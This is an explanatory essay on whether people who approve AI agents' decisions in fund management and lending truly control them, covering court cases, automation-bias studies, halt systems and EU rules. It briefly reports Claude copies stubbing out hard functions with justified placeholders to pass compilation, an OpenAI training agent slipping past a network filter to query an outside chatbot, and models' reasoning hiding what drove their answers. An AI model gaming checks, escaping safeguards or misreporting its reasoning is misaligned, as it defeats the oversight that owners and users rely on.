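A portfolio manager who is able to assess a bond can still approve an agent's purchase without assessing it. The record looks the same either way, so a firm that relies on human approval needs a way to tell a judgement from a formality. Courts faced this problem in tax cases long before AI agents, because people sometimes set up foreign companies whose directors sign whatever the owner's advisers send them.

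### Directors who sign what others have prepared

Under UK case law, a company is resident where its "central management and control actually abides". A company with a Dutch address and a Dutch director can therefore be resident in the UK, and owe UK tax, if someone in London really runs it.

The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), usually called *Wood v Holden*. Ron and Gail Wood wanted to sell their chain of card shops without a large tax bill. On the advice of the accountants Price Waterhouse, they gave about half of the shares to a company in the British Virgin Islands. In July 1996 that company bought a dormant Dutch company, Eulalia, sold it the shares for £23.7 million and lent it the whole price. Three months later Eulalia sold the shares to the real buyer for £30.8 million.

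The tax authority claimed about £12.3 million from the couple. It argued that Eulalia's only director, a trust company owned by the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, had just done what it was told. The commissioners who first heard the case found no sign that the trust company had considered whether £23.7 million was a sensible price. They thought a real decision required at least some information, and ruled against the Woods.

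The High Court overturned that ruling, and the Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court. The Court of Appeal distinguished an outsider who proposes, advises and influences from one who dictates. Nobody had dictated to the trust company, which could have refused. The judges accepted that directors who sign "mindlessly", without thinking about what the documents are, may not be managing the company, but a decision still counts if it is poorly informed.

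The First-tier Tribunal (Tax) ruled against the directors' side in *Laerstate BV v Revenue & Customs* (2009). Laerstate was a Dutch company with a large stake in the conglomerate Lonrho. Its owner, the German businessman Dieter Bock, was Lonrho's joint chief executive. Bock and Johannes Trapman, who lived in the Netherlands, were Laerstate's directors until Bock resigned in August 1996, which left Trapman as the only person who could sign for the company. Over the next two months, Trapman signed the notices that obliged the mining company Anglo American to buy the Lonrho shares for £258 million. Both men said that Trapman had been free to decide.

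The tribunal did not believe them. Bock had written to Anglo's chief executive about "my shares", and had told him by telephone that the first notice was coming. Trapman could have completed the sale from 9 October, but waited another 20 days to give the final notice. Neither man explained the delay, but Bock had been trying to renegotiate the deal at the time. The tribunal concluded that Trapman had signed when Bock told him to, and that Laerstate was resident in the UK.

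The judges described a scale from mindless signing to an informed decision. The table's last column applies that scale to a portfolio manager who approves an agent's trades.

| What the director does | Is it a decision? | Equivalent with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Signs without looking at the document | No | Approves a batch of trades without opening it |
| Knows what the document is, but does not consider whether to sign or lacks the "absolute minimum" of information needed to choose | No | Sees that the agent wants to buy €5 million of a company's bonds, but knows nothing about the price or the company |
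| Considers it with that minimum, but with less information than a reasonable director would want | Yes, an ill-informed one | Compares the price with other quotes and skims the agent's summary |
| Considers it with enough information | Yes, an informed one | Reads the company's accounts and looks at other bonds |

This standard is low because a tax court only needs to know who made the decision and where. ESMA's requirement of a qualified analysis is stricter, and the trust company in *Wood v Holden* might well have failed it. A firm that wants real control over its agents should meet the standard in the bottom row of the table, at least for its largest decisions.

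*Laerstate* also suggests what an inspector should look for. The company's lawyer argued that the tribunal should consider only the board resolutions and signatures, nearly all of which were made abroad. The tribunal instead looked at the whole course of business, including who negotiated and who instructed the lawyers. The lawyers once faxed Trapman a notice to sign by 5 p.m. and gave him no advice about it. An inspector at a fund manager could similarly pick a trade and ask the person who approved it why they did not wait for the traded company's next results. Someone who made the decision should be able to answer without consulting the agent.

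### When a lender follows a score

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered when a machine's output is itself the decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

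EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only in certain cases and with safeguards. SCHUFA's argument would have kept its scores outside this rule, because a bank always received the score and then decided whether to refuse credit.

The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

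The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders followed the score. The court did not set a percentage, so it is unclear whether a bank that departs from the score in 20 per cent of cases is still drawing strongly on it.

The two lines of cases could treat the same approver differently. Suppose a loan officer reads every file carefully and agrees with an agent 99 times in 100. Under *Wood v Holden*, she has made 100 decisions. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a court might conclude from the 99 agreements that the agent's recommendation determines whether people get loans. The difference makes sense because the tax rule is meant to locate a company's management, while the data protection rule is meant to ensure that someone must explain the decision to a rejected borrower. The SCHUFA ruling does not cover a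 fund that buys company bonds, but a lender with AI agents cannot safely assume that an employee's signature takes its decisions outside the data protection rule.

### How carefully people approve

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

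People who approve an AI agent's actions face a stream of requests. By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before each action. Users approved 93 per cent of these requests, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

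Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for signs of trouble. That is plausible, and would be good news for firms whose staff move from approving to observing. But many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. In 32 per cent of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who reached 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start. The data came from one company's product, used mostly for writing software, and a Claude model classified the interruptions.

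The same research suggests that people check less where checking is harder. Among Anthropic's business customers, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of Claude's actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic could not see whether someone reviewed the finished work later.

A later Anthropic experiment tested whether people notice when they are asked to approve a dangerous command. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that the company recruited 1,053 paid developers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the developers refused it. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which software decides whether an action is safe enough to run, would have blocked 89 per cent of these commands.

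The developers may have been less careful than they would be with their own systems, and Anthropic published the result to support making auto mode the default. Even so, the figure is very low. Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous, and that people approve 93 per cent of the safe commands and 86.4 per cent of the dangerous ones. About 0.93 per cent of the approved commands would then be dangerous, compared with 1 per cent before review. This kind of approval provides almost no protection, even though it records a person's consent to every approved command.

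Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims but accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. A fund manager should probably ask for fewer approvals too, because a person has a chance to think about each of five important trades a day, but not each of 500.

### Two firms with the same override rate

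Staff may rarely override an agent because it is nearly always right or because they aren't really checking its work. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may therefore have stepped in less because there was less to correct, but the fall in interventions alone could not have shown this.

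An examiner can tell the two explanations apart by planting errors. Suppose that two lenders each have an agent that recommends 1,000 loan decisions a month, and that staff at each reject 18 of them, all correctly, which is an override rate of 1.8 per cent. The examiner then adds 50 flawed recommendations to each lender's queue and makes sure that none takes effect, even if staff approve it.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
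|---|---|---|
| Real recommendations rejected | 18 of 1,000 | 18 of 1,000 |
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 (90%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Estimated real errors | 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20 | 18 ÷ 0.2 = 90 |
| Estimated real errors that staff missed | 2 | 72 |

Lender A has a good agent and attentive staff. Lender B's agent makes more than four times as many mistakes, and its staff let most of them through. Chance could affect these estimates, but their 95 per cent ranges are far apart. With 50 planted errors, the ranges are roughly 19 to 23 real errors at Lender A and 55 to 160 at Lender B.

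The method works only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. If the examiner plants loans to people with no income, but the agent's real mistakes are subtle misreadings of self-employed applicants' accounts, both lenders will look better than they are. Staff may also concentrate harder if they know a test is under way. Anthropic avoided this by not telling participants what it was testing. A firm could warn staff that tests happen during the year without saying when, as many companies do with fake phishing emails.

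### How much of the agent's reasoning must a person understand?

The reasons an agent writes out for a recommendation may not be what produced it, so an approver who reads them may still lack what they need for an informed decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time.

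These models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The test still shows that a fluent, relevant explanation can leave out the factor that mattered. Suppose Tarnbrook's agent recommends a bond because it misread a date in its data, then writes a sensible paragraph about the company's low debt. A portfolio manager who reads the paragraph learns an argument for buying the bond, but not why the agent chose it.

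For a single trade, that may be enough. The manager can check whether the debts are low and the price is fair, and buy the bond for those reasons, whatever led the agent to recommend it. The directors in the tax cases did not need to know their advisers' motives either. The real cause matters more when the manager decides how far to trust the agent with the next thousand trades, because an agent that misread one date will probably misread others. It also matters to a rejected borrower, because EU law entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and a plausible argument that did not cause the refusal would not provide that.

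An AI system's explanations do not reliably help people catch its errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the combined results beyond what people achieved when they saw only the answer and its confidence score.

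Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues found a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), in which people solved mazes with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Blind acceptance also fell when people could earn more for a correct answer.

An agent's explanation is therefore most useful if the approver can check it quickly. If the agent writes only that "the company's finances are strong", the approver has to take its word. The approver can spot an error within a minute if the agent instead writes "Operating profit covered interest payments 6.2 times last year" and links to the page of the accounts. The approver also needs to know enough to ask about anything the agent chose not to mention, such as a large loan that falls due next spring.

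### Half a million lines in 11 days

The translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, is an unusually clear case of a person approving work that nobody could have read. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), who created Bun and wrote its first version himself, describes how he used Claude in May 2026 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. He was tired of crashes and leaks caused by mistakes in handling memory, many of which Rust's compiler (the program that turns code into something a computer can run) detects automatically.

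The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days. Someone reading one line a second would need about 149 hours for the original, or 13.5 hours a day. The translation added more than a million lines, which would take over 25 hours a day to read at the same speed. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

Sumner's approval rested instead on tests, reviews by other copies of Claude, and his own monitoring of the process. Bun already had automatic tests with a million individual checks. They were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. Two further copies of Claude reviewed every change, with instructions to assume that the code was wrong. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the process and reading its outputs. When he found a recurring fault,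 he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

Sumner had also spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, read the resulting guide, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, some copies of Claude replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify the workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

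By the standard in *Laerstate*, this was a decision. Sumner had far more than the minimum information, considered whether to go ahead, and changed his mind after at first expecting the experiment to fail. But he decided only that the new program behaved enough like the old one to replace it, not that each line was right. Likewise, a portfolio manager who approves 300 trades after checking their total risk has made a decision about the total, and a firm should not record it as 300 separate judgements.

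### Are tests enough?

The result supports the view that good tests can replace reading the code. Claude Code has run on the new version since 17 June 2026, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed", apart from a 10 per cent faster start on Linux. Willison (2026) found evidence of the new version in his own copy.

Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, relied on tests even more directly. They had a language model translate a 648,000-line coding agent from Rust into 41,000 lines of Python, and used public benchmarks to guide each round of improvements. On this view, if a program does everything its users need, it hardly matters whether anyone can explain every part of it.

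Vaughan (2026), a software practitioner, considers Bun a cautionary tale about what passing tests proves. The new version, written in Rust, passed 99.8 per cent of the existing tests, but other programmers then counted 13,365 "unsafe" blocks in it, where the programmer, and not Rust's compiler, has to guarantee that the code handles memory correctly. Some are unavoidable, because Bun depends on libraries in older languages. But Bun moved to Rust so that the compiler would catch memory errors. Tests of the program's output cannot show how far that aim has succeeded, so someone who understood the aim had to inspect the code.

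Besides relying on tests, Sumner had Claude keep the structure of the old code, partly so that his team could still maintain it, and he planned to reduce the unsafe sections gradually. His case is therefore weak evidence that a firm can do without people who understand the result, but better evidence that a person who understands a system well can approve a huge change to it without reading most of the change.

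The tests were also unusually good because they existed before the agents started work. In a different project described by OpenAI, three engineers directed agents that wrote about a million lines of code in five months, starting from an empty repository. The team merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes, or 3.5 per engineer per day. There was no older version to compare the product with, so somebody had to decide what it should do and whether the tests measured that.

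Investment and lending are closer to the second project. A fund manager can test whether a new agent follows the rules or reproduces an old agent's trades, much as Sumner tested Bun. But no test can settle in advance whether a company will repay a bond in 2033. Until then, the main check on the agent's judgement is the approver's own, so a signature from someone who has not formed a judgement adds nothing.

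## Whether a firm can stop, instruct and replace its agents

A portfolio manager who disagrees with an agent's trade must still be able to act on that disagreement. Under Article 82(c), rights that a firm can no longer use in practice do not count.

Fund managers must be able to instruct a delegate at any time, dismiss it immediately and keep the work going afterwards. Doing this with an AI agent requires four powers. The table shows what the hypothetical fund manager Tarnbrook would need for each.

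| Power | Time | Access | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agents | Seconds to minutes | A switch that works even if the agents or the provider's systems do not respond | Someone on duty with the authority to use it | Monitoring, and income lost during the stop |
| Reverse what they did | Hours to weeks | A full record of trades, and dealers willing to trade | Portfolio managers who can decide what to undo | Dealing costs and any fall in prices |
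| Change their instructions | Hours to days | The agents' instructions and limits, and past cases for testing | An engineer and someone who understands bonds | Mostly staff time |
| Carry on without them | Weeks or months | Data and dealer accounts that do not depend on the provider | People or other agents able to run the fund | The standing cost of a fallback |

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

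Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had trouble with the first three powers in a single morning. Its software was a conventional program, much simpler than an AI agent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight was updating its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on. The function needed a counter to detect when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without testing the function again.

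When the market opened on 1 August 2012, Knight's eighth server kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails mentioning it, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. No automatic control enforced the limit, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

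Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. While attempting a repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. They could change the system's instructions but did not understand the fault well enough to fix it.

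The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI has built a much faster way to stop its own models: a central halt system for research that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, includes the system among the company's safeguards from training to release, and OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it in more detail.

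Each research job at OpenAI needs permission whenever it requests output from a model. To stop a job, staff or monitoring software mark it as terminated, and the software that runs the model rejects the job's next request, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The rejection can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores the results of earlier permission checks. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

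Two features of the design would be useful to any firm with agents. First, the check is in the shared software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in a particular program, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 explains in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Second, the models stop if the halt system itself breaks down, whereas Knight's router kept trading until someone managed to stop it.

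The 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitoring program has decided to stop the job. If Knight's unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they increased by about $148 million a minute. A halt 35 seconds after the first bad order would have left Knight with about $86 million in unwanted positions instead of $6.65 billion. But if its staff had first spent 15 minutes deciding, the total would have passed $2.2 billion before the 35 seconds began.

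OpenAI has also been slow to stop an agent, even after staff responded quickly to an alert. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

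The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI. The system covers the company's research, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down the services it sells. A fund manager that rents a model therefore cannot use this switch, but it can put a similar one in the software between its agents and the market. That switch would work even if the provider's systems did not respond.

Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to TechSpot. At that rate, a firm that spends €500,000 a year on computing for its agents would pay another €100,000 to monitor them.

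### What a stop leaves behind

Stopping an agent prevents further actions but does not undo completed ones. OpenAI could not take back the questions its agent had sent. Knight still owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares when the orders stopped, and its loss came from those positions.

A completed trade is a contract with another party, who usually has no duty to cancel it. To reverse it, the firm has to make an opposite trade at whatever price it can get. Suppose Tarnbrook's agents wrongly buy €20 million of bonds in a day. If the bonds are easy to sell and dealing costs 0.4 per cent, selling them costs €80,000. If the best price dealers offer is 3 per cent below what Tarnbrook paid, it costs €600,000.

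A firm cannot reverse some of its agents' actions. A lender cannot demand its money back early just because its agent misjudged the borrower. It can apologise to someone it wrongly refused, and perhaps pay compensation, but by then the person may have lost the house they wanted to buy.

Mills expects firms to automate routine and reversible activities end to end more readily than risky ones. A firm can make some actions reversible for a while by delaying them. If Tarnbrook's software held every order above €2 million for ten minutes, staff who stopped the agents in that time could cancel the held orders at no cost. Bond prices usually move little in ten minutes, so the delay would cost little. A broker like Knight could not do this, because its customers expect it to trade at once.

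### Giving an agent new instructions

Staff can write a new instruction in minutes, but they need longer to find out whether it works as intended. Suppose Tarnbrook tells its agents to stop buying property companies' bonds. The agents may obey but buy the bonds of builders and mortgage lenders instead, which would also lose money in a property crash. Tarnbrook's engineer could test the instruction on the roughly 800 decisions the agents made last month, while a portfolio manager checked what had changed. The firm has only one engineer, so it would have trouble doing this when that engineer was on holiday.

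Tarnbrook also shares control of its agents' behaviour with the model provider. Its staff can change the agents' instructions, data, tools and limits, but normally not the training that determines how the model responds to them. If the provider trains a new version to be more cautious about financial decisions, trading instructions that used to work may produce refusals or long requests for confirmation.

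### What a firm can learn about a rented model

A firm that rents a model can inspect the data and instructions it sent, the answers it received and the orders that followed. It can also read the provider's published test results and run its own tests. It usually cannot see the training data or the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Even with the weights, most firms could not work out why an agent bought a particular bond.

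The firm can therefore observe what the model does but has only limited means of explaining it. This is workable while the model stays the same, because its past behaviour is some guide to its future behaviour. But Mills warns that AI models update continuously instead of on fixed release dates, so a firm also has to watch for changes while using one.

A total can hide such a change. Suppose Tarnbrook keeps a set of 500 past cases and runs each new version of the model on them. The old version bought the bond in 120 cases and the new one buys it in 125. But if only 90 of those cases are the same, the new version has dropped 30 purchases and added 35, so the decision has changed in 65 of the 500 cases, or 13 per cent. Models can also give different answers to the same question, so the engineer should run the old version twice. If the two runs differ in ten cases, most of the 65 changes come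 from the update.

Some providers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, so they can run this test before they switch. A firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers can keep the same version for as long as it likes, but then has to maintain the model itself.

### When the provider withdraws the model

A provider can also stop a firm's agents against the firm's wishes. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models, which Windsurf offered in its coding software. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company got less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf could still offer its customers other companies' models and buy some Claude capacity elsewhere.

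Windsurf had not misused the model, but its access still depended on a commercial decision it did not control. A fund manager may never face this exact dispute, since it is unlikely to become part of its model provider's main competitor, but its access could depend on a similar decision.

A provider may also withdraw a model suddenly for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited use by its own staff revealed kinds of failure that its tests had missed. After the September incident, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Both pauses concerned work inside OpenAI. If a provider found a similar fault in a model it was already selling, it might have to withdraw the model just as quickly, and its customers would need a way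 to manage without it for a week or two.

### What DORA requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most fund managers since January 2025. It covers ongoing digital services, which seem to include rented AI models. A model provider is probably not a delegate under fund law, but DORA gives a firm some of the rights over its technology suppliers that it should have over delegates under Article 82(c).

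The strictest requirements apply when a service supports a critical or important function, as a model that chooses a fund's bonds surely does:

- **Audit.** The contract must give the firm, its auditors and its regulator rights of access and inspection. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance.
- **Termination.** The firm must be able to end the contract in certain situations, including a serious breach by the provider, weak security, or changes that could affect how well the service works.
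- **Exit.** The firm needs a documented and tested plan for leaving without disrupting its business or giving its clients a worse service. The contract must include a transition period during which the provider keeps the service running.

These rights were designed mainly for dealing with suppliers such as cloud companies, and they fit AI agents imperfectly. An auditor can establish whether a provider stores data securely, but not whether its model is good at judging bonds. The transition period helps a firm that wants time to change providers, but it is much less useful to a firm that has stopped its agents because it no longer trusts their decisions and so does not want the service to continue.

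Small firms may also struggle to get the terms they need. Mills expects AI to make financial firms dependent on suppliers with market power over them, and a manager with six staff has little influence over a company with thousands of larger customers. DORA makes the financial firm responsible for securing the required terms, so if the provider refuses them, the firm should not use its model for a critical function. UK firms come under separate rules on outsourcing and operational resilience.

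### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Depending on the risk and the system's autonomy, those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it with a button or similar procedure. Under Article 26, the firm using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

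The procedure must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". Halting a system is not always enough to make it safe, since Knight still held $6.65 billion of positions after it switched off its router. For a trading agent, a safe state would require at least that no orders are still waiting at dealers and that someone knows what the fund now owns.

Article 14 would not apply to Tarnbrook, because choosing a fund's investments is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list does cover assessing individuals' creditworthiness, so a bank whose agents decide on personal loans would have to comply. According to Jordan Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the EU has postponed the duty for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 without changing its content. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendments "more cosmetic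 than real" and thinks they mainly give the EU more time.

The Act does not cover how a lender should keep operating after it stops an agent. DORA covers this through its exit plans, so a European lender needs both laws to have all four powers.

### Can a firm withdraw work that it cannot do without?

On the stricter view of control, a firm that cannot operate without its agents has no real power to dismiss them. Its staff could shut the agents down, but they never would because the consequences would be so bad.

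How much harm stopping the agents would do depends on the business. Tarnbrook's agents make 9,800 decisions a year, or about 39 each trading day. At 20 minutes each, that is 13 hours of work a day, which the two portfolio managers could just about handle between them for a few weeks if they did nothing else. But a bond fund can hold most of what it owns, so they could make only the trades that cannot wait, such as selling bonds to pay investors who are leaving. A lender that receives 1,000 applications a day could not put off most of its decisions and would soon have to turn customers away.

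A fallback that lasts for months costs more. Two extra portfolio managers at €200,000 each would cost Tarnbrook's investors 0.02 per cent of the fund a year. A second set of agents, on another provider's model, would probably be cheaper and could start at once, but it would help little if both models had the same weakness. Other firms might also switch to the same provider on the same day. Mills warns that shared reliance on a few models could create common points of failure across finance.

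Part of the case for paying for a fallback is that it makes stopping the agents less expensive. Suppose Tarnbrook's staff notice a strange pattern in the agents' trades. They think there is a 10 per cent chance of a fault that would cost €10 million over the coming week, so the expected loss from doing nothing is €1 million. Stopping the agents for the week costs €200,000 if the firm has a working fallback, and is clearly right. Without a fallback, it costs €3 million, and the staff would reasonably let the agents continue.

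In this example, a firm with a fallback should stop its agents when the chance of a fault is above 2 per cent, while a firm without one should wait until it is above 30 per cent. The strict claim is therefore too strong, because even a firm without a fallback would stop agents that were almost certainly failing. But the first signs of a fault are usually ambiguous, and a firm without a fallback has lost most of its power to act on them.

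### The comparison with electricity and the cloud

One argument is that AI models are becoming another utility. Firms already depend completely on things they could not replace themselves. No bank generates all its own electricity, and many run their main systems on another company's cloud, but nobody calls them letter-box entities for it. Mills found that even the most sceptical people consulted for the review thought AI could no longer be "switched off".

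That remark was about AI in general. A firm can accept that AI is here to stay and still need to switch off a particular agent.

Depending on an AI model also differs from depending on electricity in three ways. Changing electricity suppliers doesn't affect how a firm's computers run, but changing models may change which bonds the firm buys. A firm notices a power cut within a second, but it may miss a decline in a model's decisions because they still look plausible. A model's supplier may influence whom a bank lends to, which an electricity company cannot do.

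Cloud computing is a closer comparison, because changing providers is slow and expensive. But the EU considered that dependence a risk, and wrote DORA's exit rules partly because of it. The argument works best for agents that do routine tasks, such as sorting documents, where several models give nearly the same results. It could apply to more tasks if models become easier to exchange.

Hospitals and other organisations that need uninterrupted power keep generators and test them regularly. Tarnbrook could test its fallback by switching off its agents for a day twice a year, without telling the portfolio managers in advance. It would learn how long the agents took to stop, whether any orders were still waiting at dealers, and whether the managers could find the data they needed. One day would not show whether two people could manage without the agents for a month, so once every year or two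 the test should last at least a week.
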